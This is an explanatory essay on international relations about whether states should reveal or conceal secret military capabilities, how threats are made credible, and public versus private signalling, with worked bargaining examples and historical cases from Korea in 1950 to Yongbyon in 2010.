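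A state that seizes populated territory generally needs some cooperation from the people there, because somebody has to run the power stations and pay taxes. That may be one reason, along with the lower risk of war, why states that take territory prefer places where few people live. A state that wants its rival to leave an alliance, accept inspectors or stop a research programme cannot simply take what it wants. The rival has to keep choosing to comply, so the state has to make a threat, and the rival has to know what capability lies behind it.

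## Weighing what revealing a capability costs

A rival that knows what capability lies behind a threat can use that knowledge to protect itself. A new tank still works after the rival hears about it, but some capabilities lose much or all of their effect once the rival learns how they work. Green and Long call these clandestine capabilities.

A rival's simplest response to a revealed capability is to patch the weakness it exploits. The United States has allegedly used cyber and electronic attacks to neutralise North Korean missiles. If North Korea knew which flaws the attacks exploited, it could fix them. A rival can also hide its forces better, for example by making its submarines quieter. It can copy the capability, which is a particular worry for a state that leads in AI. Or it can mobilise more troops, so that the same weapon no longer decides the war.

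### A break-even calculation

In the running example, A and B dispute 100 units, and each would lose 5 by fighting, whoever wins. A has a secret weapon that gives it an 80 percent chance of winning, but B thinks the odds are even. A can expect 75 units from attacking without warning. If it reveals the weapon and B can do nothing about it, B will concede up to 85.

Suppose instead that B finds countermeasures that cut A's chance of winning to *p*. A war is then worth 100(1 − *p*) − 5 to B, so B will concede up to 100*p* + 5. Revealing the weapon is at least as good for A as a secret war if 100*p* + 5 is at least 75, so *p* must be at least 0.70.

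| A's chance of winning after B responds | Most that B will concede | Compared with a secret war worth 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (B can't respond) | 85 | 10 better |
| 0.75 | 80 | 5 better |
| 0.70 | 75 | the same |
| 0.60 | 65 | 10 worse |
| 0.50 (B counters the weapon completely) | 55 | 20 worse |

Revealing the weapon lets A settle without a war. That is worth losing up to 10 percentage points of the weapon's effect, which is the two sides' combined cost of war. The more a war would cost, the more of the effect A can give up. If war cost each side 20 points, the two could settle without one even if B never heard of the weapon. Revealing it would then improve A's terms as long as any of its effect survived, though A might want to save it for a later dispute.

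These figures are an optimistic estimate of what A gains by revealing the weapon, because they assume that B believes A and that A gets the best deal B would accept. If the two sides split the benefit of avoiding war equally, A gets only 100*p*, and *p* has to stay at 0.75. A also has to guess how well B will respond. If B will either counter the weapon completely or fail completely, A needs at least a two-in-three chance that B will fail.

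The deal may not last, either. Suppose B concedes 85 units and finds a way to counter the weapon a year later. B holds 15 units but could now expect 45 from a war, so it has reason to reopen the dispute. A concession that B can't easily reverse, such as dismantling a factory, is therefore worth more to A than one it can.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, which strengthen the case for revealing the weapon. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, notes that forces that never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly. Green and Long describe war games in which most players lack clearance to know about secret programmes. The organisers ask them to trust that the weapons exist and will work, and one American wargamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". If lack of practice cut A's real chance of winning from 80 to 75 percent, a secret war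 would be worth 70, and the break-even value of *p* would fall to 0.65.

### Two tests for what to reveal

In his 2016 remarks about secret items in the defence budget, Robert Work summed up American policy: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." This doesn't specify which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal. Green and Long propose two tests. The first is how unique the capability is, meaning whether its owner has another way to do the same job. The second is how well the adversary can respond, which depends on its bureaucracy as well as its engineers.

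A has to consider the tests together. It loses little by revealing a weapon if B can't counter it, however unique the weapon is, or if A has a good substitute, even if B counters the weapon at once. A loses the most when it can't replace the weapon and B can easily counter it.

Green and Long use CANOPY WING as an example of an irreplaceable weapon that is easy to counter. The United States allegedly developed this electronic warfare programme in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. The United States did not hint at the programme to the Soviets, who could apparently have fixed the flaws in their systems fairly easily and may have done so for their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. The account comes from East German intelligence sources, so it is weaker evidence than a case documented by the American government.

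The United States made the opposite choice in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a civilian airliner, Korean Air Lines Flight 007. The Reagan administration released American intercepts of Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. This revealed that the Americans could listen to low-level voice traffic, a useful but hardly unique ability. To counter this, the Soviets would have had to pay for new procedures and encryption, and their air defence force was powerful enough to resist a major overhaul. Green and Long suggest that this may be why Washington felt able to release the recordings. The case is good evidence about what a state loses by revealing a capability, but weak evidence about threats, since the Americans wanted to embarrass the Soviet Union and weren't using the intercepts to demand anything.

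After the spy ring revealed that the United States was tracking Soviet missile submarines, the Soviets took the countermeasures that American leaders had feared. The United States needed years to recover some of the tracking ability it lost. Holmes describes another possible response. Soviet submarines increasingly stayed in defended waters near home, even though their longer-range missiles would have let them fire from almost anywhere. He attributes this partly to improving Western methods of hunting submarines and partly to a long-standing Soviet preference for defence.

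American officials kept their methods for attacking Soviet nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) much more secret than their intention to do so. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (Perse, 1986) reviewed congressional hearings and official defence reports from 1970 to 1985 and concluded that the Soviets had strong reasons to expect such attacks in a war, despite a few official denials. In January 1986 the head of the US Navy, Admiral James Watkins, stated the intention outright. According to a covering memorandum to the study, this could hardly have surprised the Soviets, who had probably already taken whatever precautions they thought feasible. A state can therefore sometimes lose little by announcing what it would do while keeping its methods secret.

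The United States seems to have gone further with stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect. French intelligence had obtained the "Farewell Dossier", which revealed most of what the KGB was collecting about Western technology. This allegedly allowed the Americans to feed the Soviets false details. In 1986 a US Air Force officer also helped catch a Soviet air attaché seeking information on stealth. Green and Long think the Soviets probably learned that stealth was real without learning enough to defeat it.

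In 1988 the CIA reported no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. That finding is consistent with a successful deception, but the Soviets might have failed anyway because the engineering was difficult. The CIA also thought that what the Soviets knew might have helped them focus their research. It is even harder to establish whether stealth deterred the Soviets from anything, and Green and Long claim only that it may have.

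Holmes thinks states can often show what a capability can do while hiding how it works. For example, a navy could demonstrate that it can hit ships from a certain distance without revealing the technical details of the missile and its sensors. He also cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who noticed that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck and looked invincible, while American ships stored superior missiles inside the hull and looked unimpressive.

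Green and Long's cases are few, and most concern a single rivalry. In their longer article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), they argue that states in long peacetime competition have more reason to reveal capabilities than earlier scholars supposed. The break-even calculation also changes in peacetime, because a secret weapon is useful only if there is a war. If A saw a one-in-ten chance of fighting B, the 30 units the weapon would add in a war would be worth 3 on average. A revealed weapon that moved peacetime settlements in A's favour by 5 units would be worth more, even if B had countered most of its effect.

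David Allison and Stephen Herzog responded to the article in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange about a further risk of revealing a capability, the spread of the technology. Copying can hurt A more than a patch does. A perfect patch returns the odds to even, but if B copies the weapon and uses it better, A may end up worse off than if it had never built it. Other countries might also copy the weapon and use it in disputes that don't involve B. But if rivals are likely to develop the same technology soon anyway, A's advantage will disappear even if A says nothing.

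### Provoking a response on purpose

Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, argues that a state may want to provoke the rival's response, which has so far counted as a cost. A rival that spends money defending its interior, for instance, has less to spend on forces that could attack its neighbours. The United States might even reveal a project it has abandoned as a technological dead end, hoping the rival will waste money on it.

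Mahnken advises leaders to consider how important the capability seems to the rival and how the rival's bureaucracy is likely to react. They should also estimate how quickly and easily the rival could counter it, and how soon their own side could make the next advance. This last point adds to Green and Long's tests, because a state with a better version nearly ready can more easily accept losing the current one. Some disclosures give away very little. Mahnken suggests having a B-2 bomber launch several long-range anti-ship missiles, which would show a new use for weapons that rivals already know about.

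Mahnken's shorter War on the Rocks article, *Selective Disclosure*, counts the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft among the successes of using disclosure to impose costs on the Soviet Union. But a rival can build better defences without agreeing to any demand, so a disclosure can impose costs and still fail completely as a threat. Mahnken also suggests hinting at capabilities that may not exist. Rivals can learn to discount such hints, and he himself recommends scepticism about Chinese and Russian weapons that look too good to be true.

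### Feigning weakness

A large demand can reveal a state's hidden strength even if the state never shows anyone a weapon. Slantchev's 2010 article *Feigning Weakness* uses a formal model to explain why a strong state might therefore ask for less than it could get.

In the model, A makes one demand, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, it decides whether to pay for extra forces, and then the two go to war. Only A knows whether it is strong or weak. Slantchev assumes that the extra forces are worth their cost to B only if A is strong. A strong A therefore wants B to think A is strong while B is considering the demand, but to think A is weak once B has refused.

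Slantchev states the conditions algebraically. For illustration, suppose war costs each side 5 units, arming costs B another 10, and A's chances of winning are as follows.

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strong** | 80 percent | 60 percent |
| **A is weak** | 50 percent | 45 percent |

Arming gains B 20 units against a strong A and only 5 against a weak one. If *q* is the probability that B gives to A being strong, *k* is the cost of arming, and *b*<sub>s</sub> and *b*<sub>w</sub> are what arming gains B against a strong and a weak A, B will arm when

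*q* > (*k* − *b*<sub>w</sub>) / (*b*<sub>s</sub> − *b*<sub>w</sub>).

Here the threshold is (10 − 5) / (20 − 5), or one-third.

At exactly one-third, B thinks that A would win 60 percent of the time if B didn't arm, so B will concede up to 65. If B is sure that A is strong, it expects to fight with extra forces and will concede up to 75. But B can't always accept a demand for 75, because a weak A would then make the same demand.

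In the equilibrium that Slantchev describes, a weak A demands 65, and B accepts. If A demands 75, B refuses and arms half the time. A strong A that demands 75 therefore has an even chance of getting 75 or a war worth 55 to it. That averages 65, which it could get for certain by demanding 65. So it sometimes makes the smaller demand and hides its strength.

If B initially thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong A feigns weakness half the time by demanding 65 instead of 75. Out of every three demands for 65, two then come from weak states and one from a strong state. When A demands 65, B therefore believes there is a one-third chance that A is strong, which is just low enough for B not to arm.

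With these numbers, the feint carries no risk of war. But if losses from war would be small and A would do well even against a prepared B, a strong A may prefer fighting to the smaller settlement. It will then feign weakness only if B might refuse. Slantchev describes this as luring the opponent into war.

In the model, A feigns weakness less often when surprise is more valuable. B has more to lose from being unprepared, so it arms on weaker suspicion, which makes it harder for A to catch B off guard. If a strong A's chance against an unprepared B rises from 80 to 90 percent, B's threshold for arming falls from one-third to one-fifth, and A then feigns weakness only a quarter of the time.

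The results depend on A making a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and on B having time to arm between refusing it and fighting. The model has other equilibria, and Slantchev prefers the ones with feints partly because A does better in them. In a second version, where both sides choose how hard to fight, he derives the advantage of seeming weak instead of assuming it. The more confident B is that A is strong, the harder B fights and the worse A does.

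Slantchev suggests that the same reasoning could explain secret defensive alliances. Publishing an alliance might deter an attacker, but it might also lead the attacker to build more forces or find allies. He also thinks democracies may be at a disadvantage, because open debate makes it hard for their leaders to hide their resolve.

### China in Korea, 1950

Slantchev's historical case is China's entry into the Korean War. At the end of September 1950, the American government was deciding whether to send its forces across the 38th parallel into North Korea and unite the country. It looked for signs that China would intervene and found few. China had not moved significant numbers of troops south of the Yalu River, prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy. It had issued threats in state media and through a diplomatic channel it knew the Americans distrusted. At one point it said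 South Korean troops could cross the parallel as long as American troops did not.

The Americans reasoned that a determined China would have risked more, and they went ahead. China then moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea along mountain roads. By day the troops hid themselves and their equipment. Those who had to march in daylight were ordered to stand still when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who disobeyed. In late November the American command still estimated the Chinese force at no more than about 70,000, facing over 440,000 United Nations troops. On November 24, General Douglas MacArthur launched what he expected to be the final offensive, and a Chinese counter-attack shattered it.

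Schelling found the secrecy hard to explain. If China had sent a large force early and openly, he thought, the United Nations command might have stopped around Pyongyang. By hiding its force, China gained "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence". Slantchev answers that openness could have ruined China's chances in a war. The United Nations had far superior air power and might have destroyed the Chinese troops before they reached the front. If Washington was already set on uniting Korea, it might also have responded by sending more forces.

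This explains how China could have wanted to deter the Americans and still have hidden the troops that might have done so. It doesn't prove that Chinese leaders reasoned this way. They may have concluded that nothing would stop the Americans, in which case hiding the troops gave up no chance of deterring them. Slantchev also built the model with this case in mind, so its fit with the case isn't an independent test. It is clearer that the Americans were mistaken to treat the absence of visible preparations as good evidence that China wouldn't fight, because a rival that would benefit from surprise has reason to hide its preparations.

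### Revealing a capability during a crisis

Once a crisis has begun, the rival has less time to develop a countermeasure before the two sides settle. This helps the state revealing its capability much more if the countermeasure is a new class of submarine than if it is a software patch. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses a formal model to identify three situations in which a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis.

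1. A much stronger state may reveal a capability instead of sending forces, if its rival underestimates it. Jensen imagines China surrounding Taiwan with ships and aircraft, and the United States revealing a weapon that shows the real military balance. The rival's intelligence services have to notice the disclosure and understand it.
2. When the two sides are about equally strong, a state may reveal a capability to restrain a rival whose leaders are gambling, perhaps because they feel they are losing ground. This requires good intelligence about those leaders.
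3. A state that has performed badly in another war may reveal a capability to stop rivals from lowering their estimate of its strength. Jensen expects Russia to show off new weapons for this reason after its losses in Ukraine.

The model assumes one aggressor and one defender, each treating the other's gain as its own loss. It also allows for disputes over things the two sides can't divide, such as the status of Taiwan. Jensen presents the model without equations, so it is hard to judge how large an imbalance or how much risk-taking the results require. All three situations also depend on the rival believing what it sees. This is a particular problem in the third, because after a bad war, even a state without a new weapon would want to appear to have one.

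Jensen warns that revealing a capability could cause escalation or give the rival time to develop countermeasures. A state that already thinks its rival is weak also has less reason to reveal anything. In Jensen's example, if American difficulties against drones in the Middle East had led Beijing to lower its estimate of American strength, Beijing would see little need to reveal its secret capability.

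### Transparency against security

A state may also disclose information to reassure a rival, and this can expose it in the same way. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though an agreement would save both sides money, because inspectors have to see enough to establish that a state is keeping its promise without seeing so much that they endanger its security.

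In Coe and Vaynman's main model, one state may arm, and the other may respond by arming or going to war. The states can avoid this by agreeing on limits, but only if monitoring is likely enough to detect cheating to deter the first state from trying it, and doesn't leave that state too vulnerable. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results still hold when both states may arm.

Suppose state A will keep its promise to state B only if cheating carries at least a 40 percent chance of detection. Inspections thorough enough to detect cheating that often would also reveal where A's existing forces are, which would cut A's chance of winning a war from 50 to 35 percent. This would worsen A's bargaining position by 15 units, so A will refuse the inspections unless avoiding an arms race is worth more than 15 units to it. Lighter inspections would protect A's forces but give B no reason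 to trust the agreement.

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception*, a later article on technologies with both military and civilian uses, identifies two relevant properties. If the military version looks like the civilian one, inspectors have to look more closely to detect a violation. If the technology is also built into much of a country's armed forces and economy, a close look may expose other capabilities unrelated to the agreement. A proof of compliance that disclosed nothing else would avoid this problem.

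## Choosing whom to tell: public and private threats

A state that decides to reveal a capability must also choose whom to tell. It can tell the whole world, as Kennedy did with his warning in 1962, or send an envoy to tell the rival government privately. The choice affects how much the rival believes the threat, how easily it can back down, and how many other governments learn about the weapon. Most of the research is about belief, particularly whether the rival will believe that the threatening state is willing to fight.

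### Why a public threat might be believed

Audience costs are the political damage a leader suffers for making a threat and then backing down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) builds a theory of crises around them. In its model, each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and backing down does more political damage the longer the public confrontation lasts.

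Suppose A holds 30 of the 100 units and publicly threatens war unless B lets it have 50. The odds are even and war would cost B 5, so fighting is worth 45 to B. A's leader dreads war much more and values fighting at only 25. If B refuses, A would rather keep its 30 units than fight, so the threat is a bluff.

Now suppose that, because of the speech, A's leader would lose the equivalent of 10 units at home by backing down. Retreat is then worth only 20, so A would now fight. If B knows this, it will concede, because the 50 units it keeps are worth more to it than a war.

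A smaller audience cost can still discourage bluffing. Suppose A's leader would lose 3 units by retreating. A would still back down when challenged, but a bluff would gain 20 units if B yields and lose 3 if B doesn't, so bluffing is worthwhile only if B yields more than about 13 percent of the time. B can therefore take a public threat as some evidence of resolve.

The method is dangerous when both leaders use it. If B's leader has publicly sworn never to give in, and breaking that promise would also cost 10 units, conceding is worth only 40 to B. Both sides then prefer war, although before their speeches both would have preferred an equal split.

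Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states, and should be less likely to back down, because democratic leaders answer to a stronger domestic audience. The encyclopedia article *Audience cost* notes a later argument that some authoritarian governments face similar audience costs.

### Do voters punish empty threats?

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested the idea with survey experiments on the American public. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invader won in both cases, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The penalty grew with the level of escalation and was especially evident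 among politically active citizens.

This shows that an audience cost can exist, but a threat is credible only if that cost is large enough. In the example, A's leader will fight only if the audience cost of retreating is more than 5 units, the difference between keeping 30 and fighting a war worth 25. Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* points out that Tomz did not compare the political damage from backing down with the political damage from going to war. Its two survey experiments therefore measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

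A president can also avoid some of the penalty by explaining why he backed down. In a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, audience costs were much smaller when the president cited new information to justify the decision.

Historical evidence is much less favourable to the theory. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered. They found no clear-cut case in which a leader threatened military action that the public opposed and the public then punished the leader for not following through. They treat Suez in 1956 as the clearest case of an ultimatum, and they judge that the democratic side backed down without being punished at home.

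One reason is that leaders rarely make the kind of threat the theory requires. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied twentieth-century crises and found no threat that committed a leader to something he was not already committed to. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", which left them free to claim later that the rival hadn't done the forbidden thing. They had good reason to be vague, since a leader who is still finding out how far the rival will go doesn't want his own speech to force him into a war.

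Punishment for bluffing is also hard to separate from punishment for being weak. In 1898, during a confrontation with France over Fashoda, on the Nile, the British government published its uncompromising diplomatic correspondence, which appeared to make it harder for the government to back down. But the British public was already furious with France before the correspondence came out, and senior ministers were already pressing the prime minister to stand firm. They would have punished him for conceding even if he had never threatened anyone.

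The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs* (2012). He analysed a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence of the mechanism.

Defenders of the theory reply, as the political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued, that leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down avoid threats they might have to abandon. The heavier the penalty, the less often anyone will see it imposed. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes abandon threats, and historians can examine what happened to those leaders. They add that if a threat carries no risk of punishment, that risk can't be what makes it work.

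States may also meet in one crisis after another. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* notes that a government might accept a large audience cost today if it expects the resulting peace to last. Counting who backs down therefore can't show how large these costs are, so the study estimates them by fitting a model of repeated crises to the historical record.

The reply explains why audience costs might be hard to find, but it gives no evidence that they decided real crises. A threat that relies on audience costs also requires the target to understand the threatener's domestic politics. An authoritarian government would have to realize that voters in a democracy care about broken threats and that their leader fears those voters. Snyder and Borghard doubt that such governments usually think this way, since people tend to see an opponent as more unified than it is.

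### Letting the target give way quietly

Publicity can also make it harder for the target to concede. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a crisis in which both the threatening state and its target have domestic audiences. A public threat may bind the leader who makes it, but it also makes any concession a public humiliation. A private threat is less credible, yet it can be as effective because the target can yield without its public knowing.

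The numbers from the earlier example show how (they are not Kurizaki's). B holds 70 units, and A demands 20 of them. If B refuses and A turns out to be bluffing, B keeps all 70. If A fights, B gets a war worth 45. When B believes A will fight with probability *r*, refusing is worth

45*r* + 70(1 − *r*) = 70 − 25*r*.

If B can concede in private, it keeps 50 units and suffers no political damage, so it will concede when it thinks the threat is at least 80 percent likely to be real (*r* ≥ 0.8). If conceding in public would do 10 units of political damage to B's leader, conceding is worth only 40, and B will refuse even when it is certain that A will fight, which leads to war.

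B may have other reasons to take a private threat seriously. Trager cites the political scientist Anne Sartori's argument that a state needs a reputation for honest bargaining. If rivals catch a government bluffing in private, they may ignore its next warning.

Quiet diplomacy only helps if the concession can also be kept secret. In 1962 the Kennedy administration could hide its promise to remove the missiles from Turkey for years, but a government can't secretly hand over a province. At most, it can give its public a different explanation, as de Gaulle tried to do when France withdrew from Italy.

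A private threat may also never reach its target. In May 1953, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles reportedly gave Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru a nuclear threat meant for China, to secure an armistice in Korea. Nehru denied passing it on. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser finds no evidence that the Chinese government ever received the threat, and says China made no concession it had not already agreed to. Some scholars nonetheless count the episode as a successful threat.

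### What moved the White House over Berlin

*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) compares public and private statements using records from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, repeatedly threatened the Western powers' access to West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. The study uses more than 18,000 documents, nearly all since declassified. About 4,000 State Department cables recorded private Soviet statements, about 10,700 translated broadcasts and press reports recorded public ones, and about 3,700 White House documents recorded what American policymakers thought.

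Katagiri and Min classified a sample of passages by hand, by whether they expressed or perceived a Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin, and then trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They also counted 91 hostile acts in newspaper reports, mostly the stopping of convoys and transports. Finally, they compared the weekly numbers to see what preceded greater worry in the White House.

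A 2018 preprint estimates the long-run effect of one more statement or act on the number of White House documents expressing concern. Its figures for statements cover only senior Soviet officials.

| Soviet signal | Increase in worried White House documents |
|---|---|
| Private threatening statement | 5 to 8 percent |
| Public threatening statement | 2 to 3 percent |
| Hostile act | 12 to 15 percent |

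Katagiri and Min attribute the difference between private and public statements to noise. A government speaks publicly to its citizens, allies and enemies at once, and its many statements may be inconsistent. Their example is October 1973, when the Nixon administration put American forces on worldwide alert during a war in the Middle East to show resolve to Moscow. Many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

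The evidence that actions had more effect than words is stronger than the evidence that private words had more effect than public ones. The estimate for senior officials' public statements is so imprecise that their true effect could be zero, or as large as that of private statements. Private threats may also appear more powerful partly because American diplomats were good at choosing which private remarks to cable home, whereas the monitoring service translated Soviet broadcasts in bulk.

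*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, a survey experiment with 1,203 American citizens, found the opposite ranking. Both kinds of threat made respondents think a country was more likely to stand firm, and public threats did so slightly more, though the effects were small. The Berlin evidence is a better guide to how governments react because it comes from officials reading cables in a real crisis, but it covers only one case. Neither study gives a state much reason to make a threat public just to be more credible.

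### Willingness to fight is not proof of a weapon

All of this evidence is about resolve. Katagiri and Min say that American officials struggled to judge Soviet intentions but had a much clearer picture of Soviet forces, which were easier to spy on. Fearon likewise finds that publicly observable military strength has no direct effect once a crisis begins. Leaders have already taken that strength into account when deciding whether to start one, but they have not taken a secret weapon into account.

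Suppose A's secret weapon gives it an 80 percent chance of winning, while B still thinks the odds are even. A's president goes on television, demands 75 units, and stakes the government's survival on getting them. The speech may completely convince B that A will fight, but it doesn't change B's estimate of who would win. B expects 45 units from a war and only 25 from conceding, so it refuses, and the speech has made war certain.

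B might wonder why A's president would risk a public threat without some hidden strength. Audience costs don't help B tell whether A has that strength, because a leader incurs them only by backing down. A weak A that is prepared to fight if refused would avoid them, so bluffing about its strength is no riskier in public than in private.

The opposite mismatch occurred in Libya in 2011. Muammar Gaddafi had no reason to doubt American military strength, but President Obama had announced that the United States would not send ground troops. Sechser concludes that the threat failed because Gaddafi understood American resolve correctly. Better evidence of American weapons would not have helped. When a threat fails, whoever made it therefore needs to know whether the target doubted the capability or the resolve before deciding whether to show more of the weapon or speak more publicly.

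### Telling one adversary alone

If B just doesn't know about the weapon, A can show the evidence only to B's government. Other states then don't learn that there is anything to copy or defend against, and B can yield without its public knowing why. A also avoids committing itself in front of its own voters, so it can drop the demand with little political damage if B refuses or the weapon works less well than A hoped.

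Suppose A also has a dispute with a third state, C, and expects the secret to be worth 10 units there. A public announcement would lose all 10. If A tells only B, and there is a 40 percent chance that B will pass the secret on, A loses 4 units on average, which is 6 fewer than if it had announced the secret publicly.

When A threatens B privately, it still reveals its capability to the government with the strongest reason to develop a countermeasure, and shows that government where to start. Secrecy can't protect A from the patching and arming that make disclosure harmful to it. At most, secrecy may slow B down, if B has to keep the matter from its own engineers and legislature to conceal its concession.

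B also decides how long the secret lasts. It may tell C in exchange for help with a defence, or publish the threat to make A look like an aggressor. But publishing would reveal B's vulnerability and make a quiet settlement impossible, so B has good reason to stay silent if it intends to yield.

Keeping C ignorant also has a drawback for A, which can't deter C with a weapon C doesn't know about. B may worry that a private bargain has no witnesses. If A later makes another demand, B can't easily appeal to other governments over a promise they never heard. A may therefore find it harder to assure B in private, even when B finds a private threat easier to accept.

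Who delivers the message also matters. In an account of their Berlin research, Katagiri and Min warned that direct talks between President Trump and North Korean leader Kim Jong Un might be unwise. Such meetings are seldom truly private, and they tempt both leaders to perform for the public instead of negotiating.

### South Africa's plan for staged disclosure

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and decided in advance whom it would tell about them. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament on March 24, 1993, after the country had dismantled the weapons. Waldo Stumpf, the head of the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, later described a three-stage strategy the government had adopted in 1978.

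1. South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons.
2. If its territory came under threat, for example from Soviet-backed Cuban forces in Angola, it would consider telling certain powers in private, such as the United States.
3. If those powers did not step in to remove the threat, it would consider announcing the capability publicly or testing a bomb underground.

South Africa would have sent its private message to Washington, a potential protector, instead of to its adversary. It could not hope to win a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union, but it could confront Washington with the prospect of a regional war involving an openly nuclear-armed South Africa. Washington might then prefer to restrain Moscow and Havana. A private disclosure would give Washington time to act before other governments demanded sanctions, while the threat of going public would press it to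 act quickly.

The plan had the usual weakness of private disclosure, because the United States was also well placed to punish South Africa for having the bomb. In 1977, after a Soviet satellite spotted preparations at a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, Moscow alerted Washington, and pressure from several governments led South Africa to abandon the site. If South Africa had told American officials about a finished bomb, they might have concentrated on getting rid of it.

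South Africa never formally moved beyond the first stage, so nobody knows how Washington would have responded. In the late 1980s, engineers did return to the Kalahari site and inspect a test shaft, and some analysts think foreign intelligence services were meant to notice. In December 1988, Cuba agreed to leave Angola, but the war's cost and changes in Soviet policy could explain this without a nuclear signal.

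### North Korea's guest at Yongbyon

North Korea used a different kind of messenger. On November 12, 2010, it took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, to a building at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. Hecker was travelling unofficially with two Stanford colleagues. From an observation window he saw more than a thousand centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel or bombs. His hosts said there were 2,000. He had expected only a few small groups of centrifuges, and the modern control room astonished him.

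American officials had accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium since 2002, and in 2009 North Korea had said that it was doing so. Another statement from Pyongyang would have added little, but Hecker could recognise what he was shown, and his government had reason to trust him. He briefed officials in Washington and published a report on November 20, so the disclosure soon became public. North Korea presumably expected that, but by inviting only a few experts it still controlled what outsiders saw.

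The plant was supposedly for civilian fuel, so North Korea could display a capability without making an explicit threat. Hecker warned that North Korea could convert the centrifuges to make bomb material, or might have others elsewhere. The visit also gave North Korea something to trade. In February 2012 it agreed to suspend enrichment at Yongbyon and admit inspectors, alongside an American offer of 240,000 tons of food aid. The deal collapsed after North Korea launched a rocket that April. Food shortages and a new leader in Pyongyang may have mattered as much as the centrifuges, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the display worked.

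Hecker had already seen the limits of such a display in January 2004, when officials at Yongbyon handed him a glass jar of what they said was plutonium and hoped he would conclude that North Korea had a nuclear deterrent. He told them that making plutonium was one step, and that he had seen no evidence of a working bomb or a means of delivering it. In 2010 he could report that the centrifuges were there but could not confirm that they were enriching uranium.

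## Making a claim of strength believable

Hecker believed the centrifuges at Yongbyon existed because he saw them. North Korea could have announced a plant it didn't have, but it would have struggled to show him more than a thousand centrifuges without building them. To make a claim believable, a state has to do something it couldn't or wouldn't do if the claim were false.

### How a cost can make a claim believable

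In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) explains the idea with car warranties. Every manufacturer says its cars are good, so buyers learn nothing from hearing it. A manufacturer whose cars rarely break down can afford to offer a ten-year warranty. One that makes bad cars would have to pay for too many repairs over ten years, so it offers a two-year one. Buyers can therefore learn something about a car from the length of its warranty.

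The warranty is informative because it costs the two manufacturers different amounts. Slantchev applies the same reasoning to a crisis in which a challenger gains 10 if its rival gives way. Escalating reduces the payoff by 5 for a tough challenger, which would fight if the rival resisted, and by 11 for a weak one, which would back down. The weak challenger never escalates, because it would end up 1 worse off even if the rival gave way at once. The rival can therefore assume that any challenger who escalates is tough.

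If the weak challenger gives up only 7 by escalating, it stands to gain 3 and will sometimes bluff. Even so, the loss makes war less likely. The rival has to resist only 15 percent of the time to discourage bluffing, compared with half the time when escalating is free, and the risk of war falls by about two-thirds.

### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a leader can make a threat believable. Leaders can tie their hands by arranging to suffer politically if they don't follow through, or sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilizing troops.

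Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes costly signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does later, which gives four kinds of cost.

| | The state bears the cost whatever it does later | The cost depends on whether the state carries out its threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid in advance** | Sunk costs, such as building a military base in an ally's territory | Reducible costs, such as evacuating families from a base that may come under attack |
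| **Paid later** | Installment costs, such as running the base for years | Tied hands, such as a public threat that would embarrass a leader who backed down |

Quek's example of installment costs is an American nuclear base abroad. By his rough estimate, a base in Europe costs $260 million a year to maintain. A rival might discount these payments, because the United States could stop making them. The payments are more convincing if closing the base would cost more than keeping it open.

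Reducible costs are expenses that a state can partly recover by carrying out its threat. When Kennedy announced the quarantine of Cuba in 1962, he also said that the families of American personnel were leaving the naval base at Guantanamo that day. The evacuation would be wasted if no war came, but it would save lives if one did. This made fighting slightly less harmful to the United States without helping it win.

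A few days later, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received the report just before writing his October 26 letter proposing a peaceful settlement. He had also heard that American forces were on higher alert and that an invasion was close, so the effect of the hospital report is hard to isolate.

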